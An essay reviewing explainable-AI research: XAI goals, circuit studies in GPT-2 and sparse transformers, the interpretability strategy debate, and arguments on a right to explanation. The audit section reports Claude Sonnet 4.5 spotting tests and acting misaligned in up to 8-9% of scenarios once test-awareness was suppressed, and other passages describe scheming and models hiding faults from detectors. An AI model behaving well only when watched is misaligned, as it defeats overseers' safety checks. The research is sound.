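Bau's position that understanding neural networks is worthwhile in itself is harder to find in these lists than accountability. "Discover" in Adadi and Berrada's list and "science" in Langer and colleagues' concern what people can learn from a model, such as an unknown pattern in medical data, whereas Bau is curious about the model itself. Informativeness comes closer, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues defend it by saying that models exist to support decisions. Langer and colleagues go further and treat understanding as the step through which explanations satisfy every other desideratum. Researchers may be more curious about models than these lists suggest, since someone who introduces a method has good reason to promise a use for it, whatever the original motive.

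### Matching an explanation to a goal

A list of goals does not show which method suits which goal. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) describes a three-level scheme by Suresh and colleagues that attempts to connect methods to goals. A task, such as understanding how an input affects the output, contributes to an objective, such as debugging or compliance, which contributes to a goal, such as trust.

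Buchholz offers a more general scheme, based on the principle of rational choice that people ought to adopt a means to a given end if and only if it furthers that end. In this scheme, XAI seeks to provide instruments that produce explanations of a topic for a stakeholder in order to achieve a goal. The instrument, or means, is the method that produces the explanation. The end consists of the topic, which is what needs explaining, and the stakeholder, who receives the explanation. Buchholz adds the goal because people usually want an explanation for some further purpose.

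LIME's topic is a model's predictions in one region of the data. Its stakeholders are the people who operate the system or use it to make decisions, its instrument is a simple local approximation, and its goal is trust. For a counterfactual explanation, the topic is the relation between the model's inputs and outputs, the stakeholder is the decision subject, and the instrument is a statement about a different input. Its proponents' goals are to inform people, give them grounds to contest a decision, and show them how to get a better one.

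The scheme is useful because it separates two links that can fail independently. An instrument may or may not give the stakeholder a suitable explanation of the topic, and the explanation may or may not serve the goal. Take the statement that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. It correctly explains the relation between input and output in terms the applicant can follow, so the first link holds. Buchholz thinks that such statements can also help people identify and contest adverse decisions. For recourse he considers them inappropriate, because they ignore cause and effect in the world where people have to act on them. Suppose the applicant reaches £45,000 by taking a job in another city, and misses one more payment during the move:

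score = 45 − (10 × 3) = 15

The lender would refuse again, although the original statement was correct. It assumed that nothing but income would change.

Accountability could be one of the goals in this scheme, but the scheme leaves out who gives the explanation. An ombudsman could receive the same explanation of a lender's refusal from the lender or from an independent researcher, but only the lender would be accounting for its own conduct. Buchholz acknowledges in a footnote that, according to recent work, the relation between the giver and the receiver of an explanation matters too.

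### The gap between a method and its goal

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, argue that much of the literature points out that a model lacks a capability, such as interpretability or explainability, then takes for granted that a new algorithm supplies it and that the result will serve a goal such as trust. There are no agreed criteria for when a model has become interpretable, so readers cannot check whether the algorithm succeeded. Krishnan had already argued that such terms hide the goals people really have. Renftle and colleagues focus on the reasoning that connects the capability to the goal.

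Renftle and colleagues examine the claim that explainability leads to trust by writing out the steps that authors usually omit. On this argument, users who have an explainable model can justify the decisions they base on it. They give this justification to other people, who then also understand the model and, if the justification convinces them, trust it. Renftle and colleagues see no compelling reason to think that it will convince them. A loan officer might understand the lender's model perfectly and still fail to persuade the applicant. An explanation is also not necessary for trust, since people may trust a system because of its past performance or the reputation of those who promote it.

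These objections apply more strongly to some of the quoted authors than to others. Gilpin and colleagues claimed that people need explainability to trust opaque models, and trust based on reputation is a counterexample. In his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Molnar claims only that people trust a system more easily when it explains its decisions, which could be true even if reputation also produces trust. Ribeiro and colleagues, who are also quoted as an example, did run experiments with people to test whether LIME's explanations were useful.

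However, such tests were rare, judging by the table in Langer and colleagues. Of the 78 sources they cite on whether XAI can help people calibrate their trust in a system, 67 contain no empirical test of the claim. Of the other 11, two found evidence for it, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive, for instance because the effect was not statistically significant. On accountability, 23 of the 25 sources contain no empirical test. These figures are from 2021 and exclude later experiments, but they show how little evidence researchers had when they made accountability a standard reason for doing XAI.

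Surveys can make the problem worse by repeating a hope as though it were a result. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adopts several of Barredo Arrieta's goals, including trustworthiness and fairness, and presents them as attributes that a good explanation can "grant" to a model. The survey's own example of a hiring model shows why this claim is too strong. After the developers removed gender from the inputs, the model began to reject graduates of women's colleges. An explanation could help someone notice this, but the model would keep discriminating until somebody changed it or stopped using it.

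Langer and colleagues distinguish two ways of satisfying a desideratum. It is substantially satisfied if the system has the property people want, such as fairness, and epistemically satisfied if people can tell whether, and to what extent, the system has that property. Explanations can contribute to the epistemic side of every desideratum, but for many they affect the substantial side only indirectly, by showing people what to change. Sometimes the two sides are close. For example, an explanation that helps a user understand a recommendation also increases the user's autonomy, because the user can decide more independently whether to follow it. The two sides seem furthest apart for accountability in Bovens's sense, since everyone might know that a credit agency made a mistake and still no forum might have the power to question it. Langer and colleagues partly obscure this difference in their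 table, where they describe accountability as having the means "to determine who is accountable", which is already a matter of knowledge.

Renftle and colleagues also ask what XAI algorithms can do. In their example, a curious person whose spam filter has flagged an email might want to know why the filter flagged it, how the filter works, or what makes an email spam. Renftle and colleagues conclude that current algorithms can answer only questions that reduce to how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes meaningful to people. If the lender's network worked from raw bank transactions, an algorithm would first have to translate them into something like "missed payments", and then approximate the network with something like the loan score. Both steps can be difficult, or even impossible.

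Surveys of the literature are good evidence of what researchers say they want from explanations, and a rough guide to how often they say it. They are weaker evidence of how many separate goals there are, because objectives overlap and go by different names in different articles, as *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) points out. They cannot show that explanations achieve the goals. *The role of explainability*, the health-care survey, is unusually direct in stressing that explainability is not necessary for the properties people want from a model, and that its benefits "still need to be proven in practice".

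The popularity of a goal also does not show that anyone ought to pursue it. Langer and colleagues give the example of job applicants who ask why they scored badly on a selection test. A full answer might help later applicants game the test, which would make it useless. Counting publications cannot settle whether the employer still owes them that answer, because that is a moral and legal question.

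## The case for explanation as a research goal in its own right

Surveys of the field barely mention curiosity about models, but interpretability researchers argued about it openly in December 2025. That month, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would work on more practical safety problems. David Bau and Leo Gao defended the pursuit of understanding, for different reasons.

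### Curiosity and safety as reasons to understand models

Research in Bau's lab has several aims. One is to detect when a model's output differs from what it represents internally, which Bau compares to a lie detector. Another, which Bau considers the most important, is to help people keep understanding a world full of AI, for example by teaching them things that only models have learned so far. In the talk, however, Bau instead uses the story of Galileo's telescope to defend scientific curiosity about what thinking is.

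Bau sees an opening in neural networks similar to the one Galileo found with the telescope. Researchers can now investigate by experiment how a system stores a fact, or how it represents a meaning that doesn't depend on any one language. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacle lenses, and in 1609 Galileo used their glass to improve a Dutch spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators, who saw its military potential, doubled his salary. Then he turned the telescope on the sky and found moons around Jupiter.

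The story shows that work with no practical aim can lead to a great discovery. It is a weaker guide to how much of this work to do, since nobody has counted the curious people who looked and found nothing. The discovery also depended on glass that a practical industry had already produced. A reader commented that Galileo had long been struggling with the deepest questions of his time, and Bau agreed, adding context about Copernicus's theory that the Earth orbits the Sun. Bau therefore ends up defending research on a large question that new observations could help to settle.

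Gao, who works at OpenAI, has a more practical motive. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues for fully understanding how networks work because this would help make advanced AI safe. That isn't understanding for its own sake, but Gao shares Bau's view that researchers should seek understanding before they know exactly how they will use it.

Some questions about a model are hard to settle from its behaviour. A model that behaves well in every test may have the goals its developers intended, or it may be scheming, which means hiding other goals until it can pursue them. Gao compares behavioural testing to debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs. Each run gives a little information, and the resulting picture can mislead. A debugger, which lets the programmer look inside the running program, often exposes several false assumptions at once.

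Gao also argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will probably be very different from current models. If developers don't know why a safety measure works, it may fail on such a system without warning, like software fixed by changing settings at random until it ran. Developers who know why it works can better predict what would break it. This argument depends on some of today's findings holding for later systems, and nobody yet knows which ones will. Gao hopes that small models contain patterns that recur in larger ones.

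### Testing an explanation without a user

If nobody is waiting to use an explanation, researchers can still judge it by comparing it with the model itself. In mechanistic interpretability, the explanation is often a circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a network as a graph, with its components as nodes and their interactions as edges. A circuit is the part of the graph responsible for a particular behaviour.

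Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit behind indirect object identification, a small piece of grammar, in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". A person could do this by listing the names, discarding the one that appears twice and giving the other. The researchers found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, together do much the same. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this signal to turn attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

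To test whether this circuit suffices, they kept each head only at the positions where it does this work, about 1.1% of all combinations of head and position, and knocked out the rest. Setting a head's output to zero gave erratic results, perhaps because later components rely on its usual value. They therefore replaced the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, a technique called mean ablation. The average still carries the information that there is a name at a certain place, but not which name it is. They then measured how far the model's score for "Mary" exceeded its score for "John", averaged over many such sentences:

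whole model: 3.56

circuit alone: 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10, or 87% of the whole model's result

An explanation can score well on this test and still be incomplete. Suppose the lender's network counted missed payments in two places and needed only one count. A circuit containing just one of them would pass, but developers who relied on it might repair that part and find the network's behavior unchanged. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead.

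They therefore added a test of completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked whether the two still performed alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or removed as whole groups. But a search for the most damaging removals found sets of heads that produced a gap between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original score. So the circuit accounts for most of what the model does on ordinary sentences, but it can be badly wrong about what the model would do after certain heads are removed.

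Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict mistakes. The circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

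### Smaller circuits in sparse models

Neural networks are hard to explain partly because ordinary training does not push them to keep different tasks in different places. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the training by keeping only the largest weights after each step and setting the others to zero, until about one weight in a thousand remained in their sparsest models. A component with so few connections cannot easily spread one concept over many others. They trained these models on Python code and tested them on twenty tasks, each with two possible answers. An algorithm then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task to a fixed standard.

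In one task, the model must close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Early in the network, one neuron detects opening quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. Across the tasks, the circuits still worked when Gao and colleagues ablated everything else, so they are sufficient. They are also necessary, because ablating only the circuits made performance collapse.

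| | Wang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, an existing model | A small model trained to be sparse |
| Behaviour | Choosing the right name | Choosing the right quotation mark |
| Size of circuit | 26 attention heads | 12 nodes and 9 edges |
| Replacement for everything outside the circuit | Averages over similar sentences | Averages over the training data |

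Gao's essay calls the new sparse circuits orders of magnitude simpler than the 2022 circuit. The 2022 circuit has 26 heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total, and its explanation leaves out the layers of neurons between the heads. The sparse circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test is also somewhat stricter, because it uses averages over all the training data, which carry less information about the task than the averages over similar sentences used in 2022.

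However, this comparison is between an existing model and one that researchers built to have small circuits, and the tasks differ too. Gao acknowledges the first problem. The paper also includes a fairer comparison, in which Gao and colleagues ran the same tasks on a sparse model and an ordinary one that predicted code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were still roughly 16 times smaller.

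The best evidence that they understood a circuit comes from a successful prediction about one that determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. This circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model omit the second bracket. The whole model failed in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This gives some support to Gao's hope that findings from small, artificial models will carry over to others, although the ordinary models were also small.

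The method has serious limits. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They picked three circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each one took them about a day. They also say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

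Gao concedes that a neuron or connection picked at random from a sparse model is generally much harder to interpret than one in these circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) made some progress on this, finding that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues still consider it unclear whether such models will ever allow complete understanding. They suggest that this work may, for now, be a branch of engineering in which people optimise models to be interpretable.

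Gao also reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room for measurable progress. The zero scores also suggest that full understanding is far away.

### Why the DeepMind team changed course

Interpretability researchers were under pressure to show results well before December 2025. Potts (2025) writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that they had become used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Nanda once shared the larger ambition, but by his interview with Robert Wiblin that year he considered its most ambitious version "probably dead".

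*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the reasons. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed with what complete reverse-engineering had achieved, in their own work and in others'. The redundancy that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is one obstacle, because disabling a component doesn't reveal what it does if another takes over. Models also now work through long chains of reasoning and use software tools, which makes their behaviour far more complicated than choosing between two names. There had been progress on inherently interpretable models, but the team saw no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for leading models, which fits Gao and colleagues' figures.

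The team found sparse autoencoders disappointing as a basis for classifiers and for tasks such as removing knowledge from a model. But they were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a given person or thing. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are useful for exploration, but that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it. The team made the technique a lower priority, and doubts it could have made that decision confidently by measuring reconstruction alone.

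The team therefore wants every project to have a proxy task that stands in for its real goal, which usually concerns future models that nobody can study yet. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the real goal. In one example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. Projects that start from curiosity get a fixed period of exploration, ideally about two weeks. If the researchers can't find a proxy task for their results by then, they should move on.

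This example shows that a proxy task can test understanding. Nanda and colleagues also accept a falsifiable prediction about what a model will do, and the failure of Gao's models on long lists seems to qualify. The two sides differ here on whether researchers must also say how the result bears on making AGI safe. Nanda and colleagues make AGI safety their main priority and want research to be useful within about ten years. They recognise that someone who simply wants scientific understanding has less need to plan how the work will contribute to safety, but think that even this person should test insights on objective tasks. Their argument does not show that Bau's questions are not worth asking.

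A reader commenting on the essay raised a more direct objection to Gao's goal. The reader argued that no human can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that could invalidate the answer. If Gao would settle for answers that are merely well supported, the reader saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. I think the reader is right about certainty, but an answer can fall short of certainty and still be much better supported than a few behavioural tests would allow. Gao's approach could still turn out to be the better way to get such answers.

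### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report Anthropic published with the model. One set of tests used 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intend. In one, the model works for a company, has broken its rules, and could delete the incriminating files before an inspection. The model did nothing misaligned in any of the 100 scenarios, but in more than 80 it remarked that it might be in a test.

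Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether the model would behave just as well if it did not recognise that it was being tested. They gave it one sentence describing an AI undergoing testing and another describing an AI in an ordinary conversation, then subtracted the model's internal activity on one from its activity on the other. The difference is a pattern, called a steering vector, that roughly represents being under test. They then suppressed this pattern while the model worked through the scenarios. They did the same with three other pairs of sentences and with ten features from a sparse autoencoder.

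All these interventions made the model mention testing less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose from 0% to at most 8–9%, which is where the DeepMind team's figure of roughly 8% comes from. For most of the patterns, it stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%. Suppressing ten random features produced no misaligned actions, so the increase probably didn't come just from disturbing the model.

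The effect also depended on the scenarios. The rate of bad behaviour rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios that tested whether the model would sabotage research, but did not rise in a set about financial crimes. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also improved in other ways. Even at its worst on the original 100 scenarios, it did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which acted badly in about 11% of them.

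Nanda and colleagues take the audit to show that a very incomplete understanding of a model can be enough to repair a safety test. It also supports their preference for simple methods, since the most effective pattern came from a single pair of sentences rather than a sparse autoencoder.

Gao could reasonably cite the same example in support. Researchers could not tell from the model's behaviour whether it was well aligned or good at spotting tests, so they had to look inside it to make progress. They still could not rule out that the patterns they found mixed test recognition with something closer to ethics, or that the intervention had weakened the model's reasoning. A fuller understanding of those patterns would settle how much of the 8–9% to attribute to each.

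### Objections to judging research by its payoff

A reader of the DeepMind essay objected that planning for impact steers people away from major discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Another reader replied that most progress comes from more modest steps. These claims are compatible, and Nanda and colleagues do not deny the first claim. They call complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, and argue only that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. Whether that is true depends on how many people already work on each approach, as well as on which approach is better.

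*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* focuses more on how understanding can be neglected when research is judged by other measures. A researcher who uses interpretability to improve a safety measure must do the extra work of studying the model's internals, but competes with people who may just have written a better prompt. Projects survive if they improve the measure more than their competitors do, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The essay cites a method in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. The method's developers warn that it may describe structure that isn't there. An auditor might find such a tool useful, but it would be a mistake to treat its descriptions as knowledge of the model.

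Nanda and colleagues' approach doesn't require this mistake, since it allows proxy tasks that test understanding. The danger is that researchers will choose the tasks that are easiest to score. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the DeepMind team, adds that the more people optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to diverge from the goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write about lying, which could do very well on a benchmark and miss any serious deception. Their remedy is to keep looking for ways in which doing well on the task might not serve the goal.

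A comment under that essay also gives a practical argument for Gao's side. Training a model to avoid setting off a detector may produce a model that hides the problem from the detector. Developers who understood what caused the problem could try to correct the cause instead. This is a good reason to keep some people working on full understanding, provided they achieve it before anyone needs it.

### Actionability as a middle position

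Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose actionability as a standard that they hope both sides can use. They define it as the extent to which a finding about a model leads to decisions or interventions outside interpretability research. An action counts only if people would not have taken it without the finding.

They assess actionability by concreteness, which is how precisely the researchers specify an action, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action works. If researchers studied the lender's network and wrote that their results "could make lending fairer", this would be low on both. If they recommended removing a particular input and retraining the network, the proposal would be concrete but unvalidated. The researchers could validate it by making the change and showing that wrongful refusals fell.

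Orgad and colleagues rate early work on circuits, including that of Wang and colleagues, low on both dimensions, although they consider such exploration essential. They rate Anthropic's audit high on both. They think the problem is that the field rewards new methods more than useful results. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough.

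Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare interpretability methods with simple alternatives, such as changing the prompt or training the model a little further, and not only with one another. On the AxBench benchmark, these alternatives often controlled a language model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. The comparison makes sense for someone who wants to change what a model does, but less for someone who wants to know how the model does it, since a better prompt doesn't answer that question. For explanations of a mechanism, Orgad and colleagues have a separate test, which is that intervening on the components in question should change the behaviour as predicted and leave unrelated behaviour alone.

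In a brief reply to Bau, Orgad and colleagues take Bau to be defending curiosity on the grounds that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful findings, and they say they do not disagree. They want the field to keep track of actionability without requiring every project to have an immediate use. This answers an argument much like Gao's, that understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can specify yet. But Bau doesn't require a practical use, so on Bau's view a discovery with no actionability at all could still be a complete success, and Orgad and colleagues give no reason to think otherwise.

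In practice the two positions overlap a good deal. Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. Bau praises the study as an example of expanding human knowledge, and Orgad and colleagues praise it as a validated action. Orgad and colleagues also argue that an application is good evidence that a finding is about the model rather than a product of the method, which should matter to a curious researcher as much as to an engineer.

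### How much of this concerns accountability

Most of this dispute is about how to make AI safer or better. Gao and the DeepMind team disagree about how to prevent harm from future systems, and neither discusses what a lender owes an applicant. Orgad and colleagues come closest to discussing accountability. They list policymakers and auditors among the possible users of interpretability, and say its value in policy depends on whether it makes regulation more feasible, for instance by supporting audits that non-experts can follow. They add that researchers mostly cannot yet verify that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism, even with full access to the model.

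Gao's argument about behaviour does apply to the lender, though. Two networks could refuse exactly the same past applicants even if one relied on missed payments and the other on postcodes where missed payments happen to be common. An ombudsman who had only the decisions could not tell the networks apart, but a reliable circuit would show which one penalised people for where they live. For this purpose, the circuit would need to be right about only one decision, and the rest of the network could remain unexplained.

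Even then, the ombudsman would need the power to obtain the circuit and to ask the lender to defend it. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic tested its own model and decided what to publish. Outsiders can use the published figures to ask why Anthropic considered the model safe enough to release, given that it behaved better when it recognised a test. To answer, Anthropic would have to justify its judgement about acceptable risk, which research on the model's internals could not do for it.

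## The case for explanation as a means to accountability

If research on a model's internals cannot justify a company's conduct, people may not need to understand the model to hold the company to account. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that they often don't. Kate Vredenburgh, also a philosopher, argues that people have a right to explanation because they cannot stand up for themselves without one.

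### Krishnan's argument

Krishnan's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. "Interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical feature makes an algorithm interpretable.
2. In many cases people want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination.
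3. People can pursue those goals without anything that looks like an interpretation of the algorithm.
4. Therefore, a focus on interpretability mistakes one possible solution for the problem, and people should discuss the goals directly where they can.

The first premise has plenty of support, since researchers and standards bodies define interpretability in conflicting ways. But people can make a vague term precise, and *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) offers a theory of this one. Many useful statements about models also don't depend on the term. "Each missed payment lowers the score by 10 points" is clear enough for an applicant to check without a definition of interpretability. The premise is a good objection to a contract that demands an "interpretable" model without further specification, but a weaker objection to an explanation of why a particular applicant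 was refused.

The second premise fits most of the surveys of the field, which treat understanding as a step towards something else. Bau's curiosity is an exception, but it doesn't contradict Krishnan, who claims only that the premise holds in many cases.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. For justification, Krishnan relies on the difference between the causes of an output and the reasons in its favour. Pedeferri (2021), summarising the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, quotes her comparison with a person who is asked about an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. This shows that a causal explanation is not enough to justify an output, but a justification may still need one. If the lender defends its network by saying that it relies only on how well people repay their debts, somebody has to find out whether it in fact uses postcodes.

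Where the goal is to avoid discrimination, the premise needs evidence. *Machine learning in medicine*, an article on whether medicine should give up on interpretability, describes how Obermeyer and colleagues discovered significant bias against Black people in a proprietary algorithm that a healthcare insurance system applied to millions of Americans every year. They got around the algorithm's opacity with large, detailed datasets and some ingenuity, but the article adds that seeing its reasoning would have made their work appreciably easier. So experts with enough data can detect discrimination without seeing an algorithm's reasoning, but a refused applicant has only one refusal to study. On this evidence, Krishnan is right not to claim a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

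Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go further and argue that people subject to automated decisions have a right to a justification, not an explanation. Babic and Cohen (2024) had already argued that current methods often cannot reveal the actual reasons for an automated decision or support judgements such as blame. The new paper compares automated decisions with legal ones. An American appeals court reviewing a trial judge's decision generally assesses the reasons the judge gave, without trying to discover what really moved the judge. Likewise, people trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works, because they trust the trials and institutions behind it.

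To show that understanding isn't enough for trust either, Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs. It is fair except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who understood it would trust it less. But the example supports explanation as a means to accountability, because a patient who understood the algorithm could complain about a rule they might otherwise never have learned of. Babic and colleagues accept in a footnote that learning how a process works can be enough to make someone distrust it. A forum often wants an explanation so that it can find reasons for distrust.

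The comparison with judges has a similar limit. An appeals court can review a trial judge's decision because the judge has written an opinion, but nobody writes an opinion for a network's refusal unless somebody requires it.

### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

Courts do require judges to give reasons, and failure to do so can be a ground of appeal. In a 2017 paper on explanation in law, Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and colleagues concluded that society generally demands an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing whether it was wrong has value, and there is some reason to suspect an error. The loan refusal meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third once the applicant denies having missed the payments. Doshi-Velez and her colleagues do not treat explanation as the only route to accountability. In a passage that Johnson quotes, they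 warn that badly chosen rules could stifle useful AI without improving accountability.

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues on moral grounds for a broader duty to explain. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. A colleague, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

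For Vredenburgh, a right limits what decision-makers may do. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and protect it better than the alternatives would, without imposing too great a burden. The interest here is informed self-advocacy, her term for people's ability to influence the rules, plan their lives to meet them, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. These abilities matter most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that control important goods.

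One objection is that people can correct mistakes with evidence of wrongdoing alone, without an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. Nobody explained the rejections, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint against the companies based on the test result.

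Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and most applicants have no such help. Someone rejected for a job because of a poor credit score may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this inference is doubtful. They need to know why the employer uses the score before they can see what to object to. Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers to give the relevant rule and the main reasons for adopting and applying it.

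Vredenburgh is closer to Krishnan than their papers' titles suggest. Both think people who challenge a decision need a justification, and neither thinks a list of causes provides one. They disagree mainly about whether other means can achieve the goal or the decision subject must know the rule.

The right also has to be affordable. A short explanation may leave out what matters, and a lender could hardly afford to tailor a full one to every applicant. Vredenburgh's answer is to require only a high-level description of the rules, and to give people free experts, such as caseworkers, to help them use it. She cites an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of seasonal work, and nothing in the other six, would appear to have earned this much every fortnight:

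26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000

The system could wrongly demand repayment of benefits for fortnights in which a person had earned nothing. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the system had processed their own case.

The loan applicant could not discover the false entries from the 10-point rule alone. The lender would also have to disclose that its records showed two missed payments.

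Free experts who advise many applicants could also notice patterns that no single applicant could. This would help address a criticism that Strandburg (2019) describes in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*. Some scholars thought the debate, which had focused mainly on explanations to decision subjects, neglected accountability to the public.

Vredenburgh's proposal is most vulnerable when a network is so complicated that any high-level description of it is inaccurate. She would rule out such a system for high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute entitlements if people cannot learn how to meet its rules. She would accept rougher explanations for decisions about other benefits.

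### The double-standard objection

Human loan officers are not very transparent either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) quotes a researcher's remark that a well-dressed young person has a better chance of a loan from a human credit checker than an unshaven, dishevelled one. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Even an official who has thought carefully usually gives only a decisive factor and a few lines in its defence. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of algorithms should aim for this level of detail, and that people who demand access to a system's inner workings can be asking for more than is useful.

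In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reconstructs Zerilli and colleagues' argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. The conclusion that this worry is a mistake is stronger than some of what Zerilli and colleagues write. They support a right to explanation of some kind and even join calls for greater transparency, but they dispute the form the right should take.

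In three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found evidence that people do apply a double standard, demanding less transparency from humans than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), who reported on the study, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. That would explain the double standard without justifying it, but demanding transparency from algorithms can still be reasonable even if the motive is poor.

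Vredenburgh can accept most of the objection, because her argument applies to any opaque institution. Her opening example, Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, involves no computers. If loan officers also explain their decisions poorly, she can ask them for better explanations too. Günther and Kasirzadeh instead defend the double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, and specify two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

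An opaque network also differs in practice from an opaque officer. An ombudsman can put further questions to the officer, who has something to lose by lying. That deterrent doesn't apply to a network, and a fault in the network may affect every applicant, whereas a prejudiced officer affects only the cases they handle. These differences show that someone at the lender has to be able to answer for the network, though not that the ombudsman needs a diagram of it.

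### Asking for reasons or judging outcomes

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) doubts that people can get the explanations they need. We can partly explain an event by naming a factor that made a difference to it, such as the lack of a long loan history when a mortgage is refused. But an applicant who wants to know whether the refusal was fair must also ask for the reason loan history counts. It might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might count only because rich people tend to have more of it, which is arguably less fair.

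Taylor sees three difficulties with a right to explanations of automated decisions. First, it may be impossible to identify which factors made a difference inside an opaque system. Second, an automated system has no reasons of its own to give. Third, such a right would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers faced, so the case for it would have to be very strong. Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object without knowing how it does so.

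The second difficulty affects a right against the machine more than a right against the lender, since the lender chose the system and presumably had reasons. Taylor replies that companies often keep their reasons secret too, but a law could change that, and Taylor accepts that people could reasonably ask a more open company for its reasons. The first difficulty is more serious, because a lender that bought an opaque network may not know why loan history matters to the network's output.

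Judging outcomes also works better for groups than for individuals. A lender could treat every group fairly and still refuse one applicant because it wrongly counted two payments as missed. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve all the purposes people have for explanations.

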